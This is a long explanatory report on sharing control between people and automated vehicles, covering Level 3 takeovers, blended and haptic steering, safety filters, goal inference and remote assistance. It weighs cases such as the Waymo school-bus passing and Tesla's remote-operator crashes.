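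The car therefore stays in control after the ten seconds are up, and would bring itself to a stop for the slowest drivers in the illustrative table. But stopping takes a lot of road at high speed. The regulation generally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and another 35 while braking at that limit. At 130, the figures are 361 and 163 metres, or more than half a kilometre in total. Stopping in a lane is also far more dangerous when the traffic behind is doing 130 than when it is moving slowly.

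British law calls the person in the seat a user-in-charge. The Department for Transport explains that this person must be able to operate the controls, but is not a driver while the car drives itself and does not have to monitor the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, they are not liable for how the car drives during that time. That protection ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out, even if they haven't responded, so they could be legally responsible for a car they haven't begun to drive.

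### Who still sells Level 3

Mostafavi and colleagues name Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as examples of Level 3 systems that reached the market. Honda's was a trial, with 100 cars leased in Japan from 2021. Drive Pilot worked in German traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour from 2022 and up to 95 from 2025. It gives drivers ten seconds to take over, according to Liang.

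BMW is retreating from Level 3, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 before bringing it to market. General Motors, however, announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models for limited use, one at up to 50 kilometres an hour and the other at up to 80.

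### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

The argument for skipping Level 3 is that the car relies on a person when that person is least prepared. Bainbridge's objection to automation that leaves people the hardest cases applies in full. In the British study, for example, people steered past roadworks while a game played beside them. A better alarm may only make drivers grab the wheel sooner. On this view, carmakers should keep the driver watching until the car can reach a safe stop everywhere it drives itself, and after that they should no longer rely on the driver.

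Defenders of Level 3 can reply that this treats all takeovers as emergencies. In a traffic jam at 40 kilometres an hour, a takeover request usually comes because the jam is clearing. The car can give plenty of warning, and if the driver doesn't respond, it can stop among vehicles that are barely moving. Drivers get back some of the time they would otherwise spend watching slow traffic, which they do badly. Few of the experiments above are evidence against this kind of system, because most tested drivers at motorway speeds with about seven seconds to avoid a crash.

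The defenders are right about slow traffic, provided the car also makes it hard to take over badly. If a driver in a jam never responds, the car ends up stationary with its hazard lights on, but a driver who grabs the wheel without looking may steer into the next lane and hit a motorcyclist. The car could reduce that risk by requiring a deliberate confirmation and checking that the driver's eyes are on the road before handing over control, except when the driver is clearly trying to avoid a collision.

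The conditions that make Level 3 defensible also make it hard to sell. BMW and Mercedes-Benz customers were paying thousands of euros for systems they could seldom use. Allowing higher speeds and more roads is the obvious way to make the systems worth the money, but that version has the weakest safety case. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car would have to predict its limits half a kilometre ahead, handle every sudden event without the driver, and find a safer place to stop than a live lane. A car that could do all of that reliably would hardly need the driver as a fallback, so its maker might as well build a Level 4 car.

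## When person and machine steer together

Shared control avoids handovers by having the person and the machine act on the same controls at the same time. The driver keeps steering throughout, so they have less to catch up on when something goes wrong. But the driver's and the machine's steering inputs will sometimes conflict, so shared control needs a way to settle which direction the vehicle takes.

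### Blending two commands

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × human input + α × machine input

If α is 0, the person has full control, and if α is 1, the machine does. If α is 0.5 and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers 4 degrees left, the car steers 7 degrees left.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, proposed that α should rise with the machine's confidence that it has guessed the person's goal. One of their measures uses only distance:

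confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted goal, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 20 centimetres and a robot's hand is 5 centimetres from a bottle, the confidence that the person wants the bottle is 75%.

Eight students tried this with a robot arm that copied their own arm movements. In a "timid" mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but levelled off before the robot took full charge. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks lasted about 28 seconds on average, and took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot headed for the wrong object rather than the right one. When the robot guessed correctly on hard tasks, every user was faster with aggressive help, but timid help was better when the guess was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only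 if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. The limit for a car would have to be much lower, because a wrong guess there can cause harm as well as delay.

Strong help also made the goal harder to predict, because people moved less precisely when the robot did most of the work. Some users followed the robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control.

Later systems try to protect the person's influence. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α at 0.8. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person more control when the two commands differ, when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the person pushes hard.

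### When the average is a crash

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the car must pass at least 1.5 metres to one side of its centre. The driver steers to pass 2 metres to the left, while the machine steers to pass 2 metres to the right. Both choices are safe, but most averages of them are not:

| α | Where the car passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 m left | Clear |
| 0.3 | 0.8 m left | Crash |
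| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Crash |
| 0.8 | 1.2 m right | Crash |
| 0.9 | 1.6 m right | Clear |

The car hits the obstacle for any α between 0.125 and 0.875. Capping α at 0.8 to keep the person in control would prevent the machine from avoiding the obstacle by itself.

According to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), blending of this kind remains one of the most widely used methods despite this weakness. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) showed that it makes sense only if the person and the machine each have a single best path, with the alternatives clustered around it. An obstacle in the middle of the road creates two good paths with a bad one between them. A better planner would consider both good paths and score each for safety, efficiency and agreement with the driver. Here left and right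 are equally safe, so it would follow the driver left.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a person can almost always break a deadlock in blended control by changing their input. That helps when a robot arm has stopped between two cups, but a driver heading for an obstacle may not have time to try a different input.

### Feeling the machine through the wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so the driver can feel where the machine is steering. A basic version uses this formula:

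torque = k × (machine's target angle − actual wheel angle)

If k is 0.5 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees from the target feels a torque of 5 newton metres. That is like a weight of just under 3 kilograms hanging from one side of a 38-centimetre wheel. The driver can relax and let the wheel turn, or stiffen their arms and overpower it. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) capped the torque at 5 newton metres so that drivers could always overpower it.

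*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared this with two designs in which control switches completely. With "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. With "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 10 metres a second past ten obstacles per run, each appearing four seconds ahead. In every run, the driver couldn't see two of the obstacles, and the automation couldn't detect two others. When the driver or the automation steered alone, they avoided every obstacle they could detect and hit the other 20%.

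| Obstacles hit | Haptic sharing | Autopilot | Active Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could detect it | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the automation could | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Only the driver could | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| All | 1.8% | 3.0% | 6.7% |

Haptic sharing had the fewest collisions, but the only statistically significant difference between the designs was Active Safety's poor result with obstacles that the driver couldn't see. Sharing control also caused a few collisions with obstacles that the person and the machine would each have avoided alone.

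When the automation missed an obstacle, its force pulled the car back towards the centre line, where the obstacle was. Drivers with haptic sharing still avoided 64 of these 66 obstacles. On average they began to swerve 9.7 metres before the obstacle, compared with 12.1 metres when both driver and automation could detect it. The misleading force, or doubt about what the automation had detected, seems to have delayed them by about a quarter of a second. The automation planned a new path every 0.3 seconds from the current wheel angle, so if a driver started to go left around an obstacle, the next plan would tend to go left too.

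Drivers get used to a continuous guiding force, and their steering is briefly affected when it cuts out just before a bend. In simulator tests, guidance that acted only when the car strayed from the middle of the lane had no such aftereffect. But it didn't keep the car as close to the centre as continuous guidance did, and drivers found it less satisfying.

### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the person's command alone unless it would lead to an unsafe state, and then makes the smallest change that prevents this. In the earlier example, it would do nothing, because the driver's choice to go left was safe. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for a racing simulator. The rule fits on one line:

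choose u to minimise ‖u − u_human‖², subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ × V(x)

The driver's command is u_human, the command that reaches the car is u, and x is the current situation. V(x) is the smallest safety margin the car would have from now on if it drove as safely as possible, and Q(x, u) is the smallest margin if it first carried out command u and then drove as safely as possible. The margin here is the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest car, whichever is closer. The constant γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) limits how quickly the margin can shrink.

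Suppose V is 2 metres and γ is 0.9, so any command must leave a margin of at least 1.8 metres. A command that leaves 1.9 metres goes through unchanged. If the driver brakes too late for a bend and the command would leave only 1.5 metres, the filter adds just enough braking or steering to bring the margin up to 1.8.

The older last-resort filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then overrides the driver completely. Oh and colleagues compared the two filters with 83 people, who drove for ten minutes with one of them or with no help. Their filter intervened more often than the last-resort one (30.3% of the time against 19.7%) but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the paper's scale). It almost eliminated failures, which would mostly have been cars leaving the track. Drivers felt more in control with it than with the last-resort filter, and not significantly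 less in control than with no filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, so intervening earlier mainly improved how the car felt to drive.

The filter doesn't need equations for how the car moves, but its estimates are only as reliable as the simulator in which it learned Q. The training covered 12.8 million steps, with one circuit, one model of car for the driver, an ideal track and no wind. On ice, a command that it rates as leaving 1.8 metres might leave none. It also depends on the engineers having correctly defined failure and what the controls can do. Oh and colleagues did not train it against opponents that deliberately swerve into the car, because a filter trained that way would never allow overtaking. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the learned values are correct, which they did not try to prove. They also warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter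 and fail to develop their own skills.

### Guessing where the pilot is going

A filter can work without the person's destination, but a machine that helps someone reach a destination has to infer it. Dragan and Srinivasa did this by comparing the path so far with the most direct route to each possible goal. As in reward inference, a goal is less likely if the person's behaviour would be a wasteful way to reach it.

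Suppose a drone pilot has flown 10 metres. Landing pad A is 20 metres from the starting point and 12 metres from the drone, so going there would mean a 2-metre detour. Pad B is 24 metres from the starting point and 15 metres from the drone, so the detour would be 1 metre. If both pads were equally likely at first, and each metre of detour makes a goal 2.7 times less likely, the probability that the pilot is heading for B is now 73%, even though A is closer.

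The assistant then has to decide how much to help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) concludes that the assistant should help less when the person's goal is uncertain and more when the surroundings leave less room for error. If none of the known goals explains the person's input, the method in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) returns control to the person.

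Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used no list of goals in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their "copilot" is a neural network that estimates the value of every possible action from the vehicle's state and the pilot's current command. It then picks the action most like the pilot's from those whose value is close enough to the best. A tolerance setting determines what counts as close enough. At 0, only the best action qualifies, and at 1, the pilot's own command always does.

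Four people tested the copilot on a Parrot quadcopter in an indoor flight room, seeing only the view from the drone's camera. They had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. Each person flew 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot. They rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot. The pairs also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few pilots.

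The drone test is also weaker evidence of goal inference than it seems. The tolerance was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot and copilot took turns. Pilots turned the drone towards the object, then let the copilot fly to the pad. The copilot didn't need to know which object they had chosen, as long as it kept the camera pointing the same way. A lunar-landing game with 12 players was a better test, because the copilot could change players' commands while they were pressing keys and had to infer the landing site from those commands. Every player landed more often and crashed less often with its help.

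The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) learned only in simulation to infer the landing site from the pilot's actions, and then helped people land a real drone. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) extended this help to missions with several tasks. Recent tests on other robots suggest that people still dislike confident wrong guesses. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 users preferred its method for a remotely controlled robot. They said that one alternative "often resisted their inputs" and another kept interrupting them because it had predicted the wrong goal.

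### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

A machine can also act in order to see how a person responds. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had a simulated self-driving car do this to find out whether the driver of another car was attentive. The car planned its actions to increase this score:

score = uncertainty before − uncertainty after + λ × driving score

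The driving score includes avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose the car initially estimates a 50% probability that the other driver is attentive rather than distracted. If the car stays in its lane, either kind of driver will carry on as before, so the car learns nothing. If it edges towards the other lane, an attentive driver might slow down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. If the other driver then slows down, the probability that they are attentive rises to 82%. If not, it falls to 11%.

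Eight people drove in a simulator while either paying attention or playing a game on a phone. The autonomous car identified whether they were paying attention significantly more accurately when it edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched forward at a junction than when it only observed them. It also backed off when they seemed distracted, such as by braking less or returning to its own lane. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the approach to groups.

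Probing a driver can change what the probe is meant to measure. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response. Feng (2026) similarly notes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a car's own driver behaves differently when the car interacts with them.

Inching forward at a junction seems acceptable because human drivers do it, the movement is slow and easy to see, and the car can stop if nobody reacts. Braking in front of someone to check whether they are looking is much harder to defend, because it is most dangerous for the distracted drivers it is meant to detect. At a minimum, a probe should be safe even if the other person doesn't react. The 2016 planner did not guarantee this, because it traded safety against information using a weight the researchers chose by experiment. A safety filter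 could add a firm limit.

Testing how a stranger reacts to a manoeuvre imposes on someone who hasn't agreed to it, even if the manoeuvre is safe, so the car should keep its distance instead whenever that would work about as well. The car has more freedom with its own driver, who can consent in advance and can answer a question instead of reacting to a manoeuvre.

### Who has the final say

If the person can always override the machine, a driver can steer into a motorcyclist whom the car has detected but the driver hasn't seen. Letting the machine block the person's commands can prevent this, but a faulty sensor can then make it block a command that would have avoided a crash.

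The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of the second danger. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) attributes the failures of its automatic manoeuvring system to a fixed division of authority combined with faulty sensor data. The system repeatedly intervened when it should not have, with catastrophic results. As one remedy, the paper proposes adjusting the limits on assistance based on a model of how the operator would cope without help.

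The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues seems to favour leaving the final say with the driver. Active Safety, in which the automation could overpower the driver, did worst with obstacles that only the automation could detect, which is where it should have been most useful. The drivers had their hands on the wheel and saw no obstacle, so some may have resisted a turn that made no sense to them. However, the automation's only planned fault was missing obstacles. It never swerved for one that wasn't there, so the experiment can't show how much harm a wrong intervention would do.

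Who gets the final say should depend on who is more often right when the driver and the machine disagree. Suppose in 1,000 risky situations the driver is wrong 20 times and the machine 5 times, never both at once. Giving the final say to the machine instead of the driver would cut the errors from 20 to 5. But if a sensor fails, the machine may be wrong in every disagreement, and the same rule would let it repeat its mistake until the vehicle crashes.

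A machine should give up some control when a person keeps resisting it. This happened to some extent in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, where users who pulled away from the wrong object lowered the robot's confidence until it followed them. But a driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake also pushes hard and doesn't let up, so persistence alone doesn't prove the person is right.

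Letting the machine overrule the driver is easiest to justify for automatic emergency braking, which is brief and already prevents many crashes. It is harder to justify for steering, because a wrong swerve can put the car in front of oncoming traffic. Drivers can also often switch a system off before the trip starts. Oh and colleagues cite drivers who disable lane-keeping systems that bounce the car between the lane markings, even though those systems reduce lane departures. A gentler system may well prevent more crashes than a stronger one if drivers are more likely to leave it on.

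## Helping or driving a vehicle from a distance

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, a person has to help it over a mobile network because nobody is at the wheel. A remote assistant only advises the vehicle, which can reject the advice, while a remote driver controls it directly.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to dispatchers advising human lorry drivers. Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because its agents answer one question, usually in seconds, and then help a different car, rather than following one vehicle through its trip.

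### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a hotel's pick-up area and finds traffic cones across its lane. Judging from the Motional and Waymo letters, a request would go roughly like this:

1. The software detects the cones but can't tell whether the whole lane is closed, so the car slows down or stops.
2. The car sends camera images and a question, often with a proposed plan, such as moving over two lanes.
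3. Other software assigns the request to a free agent who has trained for that kind of question.
4. The agent looks at the scene and approves the plan, suggests another path or answers the question.
5. The car checks the answer against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool. If advice can't solve the problem, the company sends a crew.

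Waymo's letter gives an example of step 5. An agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining traffic, and the car did so.

Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they request remote help. Waymo's cars sometimes request it while driving normally, even when they could confidently continue without it, and they resolve the great majority of requests before an agent replies.

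Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a rider has left or whether the cabin is clean. Agents also handle emergencies. When a Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

### When a car should ask

Being uncertain isn't enough reason to ask for help, because the answer may not change what the car does. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a driving system that consults a larger AI model in a data centre only when its uncertainty is relevant to the decision. The general idea fits in one line:

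gain from asking = expected cost of acting now − expected cost of acting on the answer − cost of asking

Suppose a car detects something in its lane that is either an empty bag or a solid box. Driving over a bag loses no points, hitting a box loses 100, and asking for remote help loses 2 for the delay and staff time.

| Situation | Best choice without asking | Its expected cost | Expected cost with the right answer | Gain from asking |
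|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to be a bag, going around costs 10 | Go around | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 99% likely to be a bag, going around costs 10 | Drive on | 1 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| 70% likely to be a bag, going around costs 0.5 | Go around | 0.5 | 0.15 | −1.65 |

The car should ask only in the first case. In the third case it is just as uncertain, but the next lane is free, so it can go around whatever the object is.

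The figures in the table are for agents who are always right. If they mistook 5% of boxes for bags, the gain in the first case would fall from 5 to about 3.7. The chance of a wrong answer therefore reduces the expected benefit of asking.

A car that requests help too often holds up traffic and makes other cars wait longer for a remote agent. It also gives agents a long run of easy questions with the same answer, which can make them complacent. A car that requests help too seldom must act on an uncertain choice, or it stays stopped in the road until somebody notices. Waiting is a bigger problem for a drone than for a stopped car, because hovering drains its battery.

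The answers can also reduce the need for later requests. Motional turns paths that people have reviewed into training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, a drop Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the number of requests rose or fell.

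### What the companies told Senator Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the letters and adds figures from follow-up correspondence. The delays in this table are one-way unless the entry gives both directions.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
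| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's letter describes direct control as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10. Tesla argues that direct control lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a crew or the emergency services.

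Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

Aurora's refusal to allow remote driving also improves security. If a lorry can't accept steering commands from Aurora's staff, it can't accept them from an intruder either. An intruder could still send false advice, so the lorry's own checks on the advice it receives matter.

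The working conditions described in the letters also vary a lot. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring applies less to people who answer questions than to people who watch for rare faults, but an agent at the end of a 12-hour night shift may still misread a scene.

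### Criticisms and replies

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people step in. Markey's office argues that without that figure, the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replies that the number of requests is "not material", because its cars resolve most of them alone, and that the figures would help competitors. May Mobility says that companies have no standard way of measuring this, so comparisons could mislead.

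Those are fair objections to publishing a bare count of requests. But Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, a figure that would exclude requests the cars resolved alone. A regulator could define the measure so that all companies counted the same thing. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a number that bears directly on safety claims.

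The second dispute is about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. They need a Philippine driving licence and training in local American road rules, but not a US licence. The other companies require a US licence, except for a few Motional agents who can't get one because of a disability. Markey's office considers Waymo's practice an unprecedented safety risk and also objects to the longer delay.

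In *Advice, not control* (2026), the public version of its letter, Waymo replies that the vehicle decides whether to use the advice and that all its agents have driving licences. It reserves complex emergencies for staff in the United States. It adds that the route through the network affects delay more than physical distance does, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office points out that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer, but the difference is only a tenth of a second. The criticism about licences is stronger, because a person who learned to drive under other rules may not know what an American sign or signal requires.

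### What a delay costs

The distance a car covers before new information can affect it is simply its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Speed | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 mph | 3.4 m | 6.7 m | 13.4 m |

The video shows a remote driver where the car was a moment ago, and the driver's command to brake then takes time to reach the car. With Motional's figures, the two delays add up to 0.38 seconds, although Motional doesn't drive its cars remotely. At 30 miles an hour, a car would travel 5.1 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while the person reacts. The delays also make steering harder, because a driver who doesn't see the car respond may turn the wheel too far and then have to correct it.

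The delay also depends on how much data is sent. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured delays over 5G in a laboratory. Sending about 25 megabytes of raw camera images took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds on a public network and 430 to 460 on a private one. Sending a 40-kilobyte description of the scene took 80 to 200 milliseconds on the public network. The 25 megabytes match the size of six uncompressed images. An ordinary video link would compress them, so the gap should be smaller in practice.

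Markey's office cites research that "suggests" 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous. The source is a 2019 driving-simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* It measured how well 28 people drove with different delays and how demanding they found it. Performance was already worse at about 300 milliseconds. This is good evidence that delay impairs remote driving, but it doesn't establish a crash rate or a threshold below which remote driving is safe. A person in a simulator notices the time between turning the wheel and seeing the result, so the 300 milliseconds should be compared with the round-trip delay in a real remote-driving system. A delay of 150 milliseconds each way would already add up to about 300.

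The study didn't test advice to a stopped car, where delay has a different effect. The car stays still during the delay, but people around it keep moving. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 centimetres in the extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to reach the Philippines, and 7 metres if the agent spends five seconds looking at the scene and answering. Most of the risk that advice will be out of date therefore comes from the time the agent needs to think, which a faster network can't shorten, so the car has to check the scene again before it moves.

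Markey's office worries about a vehicle that needs advice to get out of sudden danger. The companies say their vehicles don't wait for advice in that situation. Waymo says its requests for advice aren't designed for avoiding collisions, and Aurora says a lorry that gets no reply would do something safe, such as pull off the motorway. Markey's office says this assumes the vehicle can always reach a safe place unaided. That assumption is the right thing to test, and a low average delay in getting advice wouldn't show that it holds.

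### The school bus in Austin

Markey's office also doubts that vehicles reliably reject bad advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a case that supports this doubt. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals.

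An empty Waymo was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody crashed. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) attributes the question to the other vehicles passing the bus, so human drivers breaking the law may have lowered the car's confidence in a correct decision.

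Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated view. The NTSB hasn't published the agent's qualifications, but the agent was in Michigan, so this wasn't a mistake by Waymo's overseas staff. Delay is also unlikely to explain the mistake, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A picture from half a second earlier should have shown them too, unless the camera's view was poor. Investigators have not yet explained why the agent said no.

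Waymo's claim that its cars reject bad advice is most convincing when the advice is a path. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question about a bus. The car could have rejected that answer only by relying on its own detection of the bus, but the software had sent the question because that detection was uncertain.

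It could still have given some weight to its own estimate. Suppose, as an illustration, that the software was 80% sure the bus was loading and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%

A one-in-six chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high when waiting takes perhaps half a minute. If a second agent independently said no, the probability would fall to about 1%. But two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be higher. For this kind of question, it would be sensible to let one person tell a car to stay put but require stronger evidence before it moves.

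The remote agent was only part of the problem. Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passings of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, and the Austin case came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further passing on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says he expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, the case shows that a vehicle can follow bad advice, but not how often this happens.

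### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

Remote driving removes or at least weakens the vehicle's check on the person's judgement. By October 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*).

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
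| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that the fence crash caused a minor injury. The other four crashes caused only property damage. The first two, also covered in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. Tesla formally coded the last three as remote operation.

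In Dallas, a car had stopped on a residential street between a concrete mixer and an SUV, and it touched the SUV when the operator drove it forward. In Houston, the operator was trying to get a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a stump.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but takeovers that end safely don't produce crash reports. To get a crash rate, we would have to divide the five crashes by the total number of takeovers, which Tesla doesn't disclose. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be a rate of one in 100, while five in 50,000 would be one in 10,000. We would also need a baseline, since operators take over mainly when a car is already in an awkward spot. The best one would be the crash rate of people who get into the same cars and drive them out by hand.

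The reports don't establish how much delay contributed. At 8 or 9 miles an hour, a car covers nearly 2 metres in half a second, so a delayed picture could easily matter. At 0.4 miles an hour, it covers only 9 centimetres in that time. That might be enough to hit something in a very tight gap, but poor views of the car's corners seem at least as likely a cause. Cameras may also fail to show a stump hidden in grass.

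Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) contrasts these crashes with Waymo's unused recovery tool and treats Waymo's caution as the better policy. Tesla has a reasonable case for moving a stuck car, because a stationary one can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and avoiding that may justify risking a scrape at 1 mile an hour. The case for allowing 10 miles an hour is weaker. A car at 9 miles an hour carries about 20 times as much energy as one at 2, so a lower limit would make the worst of these crashes milder. It would also give the operator more time to notice a mistake. Rescues usually cover only a short distance, so driving more slowly would add just a few seconds.

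### Rules for remote staff

Germany regulates remote assistance and remote driving separately. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle. The supervisor can approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. A regulation that took effect in December 2025 allows companies to drive vehicles remotely on public roads in approved areas, as a five-year trial.

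In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee vehicles that have no user-in-charge. The Law Commission of England and Wales addressed remote driving separately in *Remote Driving* (2023). It advised the government to prohibit driving from beyond the line of sight without a safety driver in the vehicle, unless the company has special permission. It also recommended a ban on remote driving from abroad, because British police couldn't easily act against a driver there. It proposed that remote drivers shouldn't face prosecution for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. This would prevent the worst version of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a network fault.

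The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey's office wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before companies expand further, but its report doesn't propose a maximum delay or a test for agents. There are narrower requirements, such as California's training rules for remote staff. Zoox says that the federal exemption for its vehicles explicitly permits remote guidance and includes training and reporting requirements. Companies mostly follow voluntary guidance. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the industry's own best practice. Such an audit can confirm that a company trains people as it says it does, but it can't prevent every mistake, and a few months later an agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer.

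A useful federal rule would probably start by requiring companies to report each time human advice changed a vehicle's behaviour, and what happened next. Regulators could then compare the error rates of advice and remote driving, which would give them some basis for setting limits on speed and delay.

### Software that answers the request

Researchers are also trying to automate the remote assistant's job. In *Risk-Adaptive Edge–Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model in the car describes the traffic, and a larger model in a data centre recommends a manoeuvre when the car requests help. Authority is divided as it is with a human remote assistant. Neither model controls the steering or brakes. Simpler, rule-based software in the car checks the recommendation and carries it out if it passes, and automatic emergency braking can still intervene.

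The system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* sends the camera image to the data centre. A more accurate vision model identifies the objects again, a second program checks their outlines, and a language model plans what the car should do. This could shorten the wait for an answer, and it would avoid the fatigue that human operators face on night shifts.

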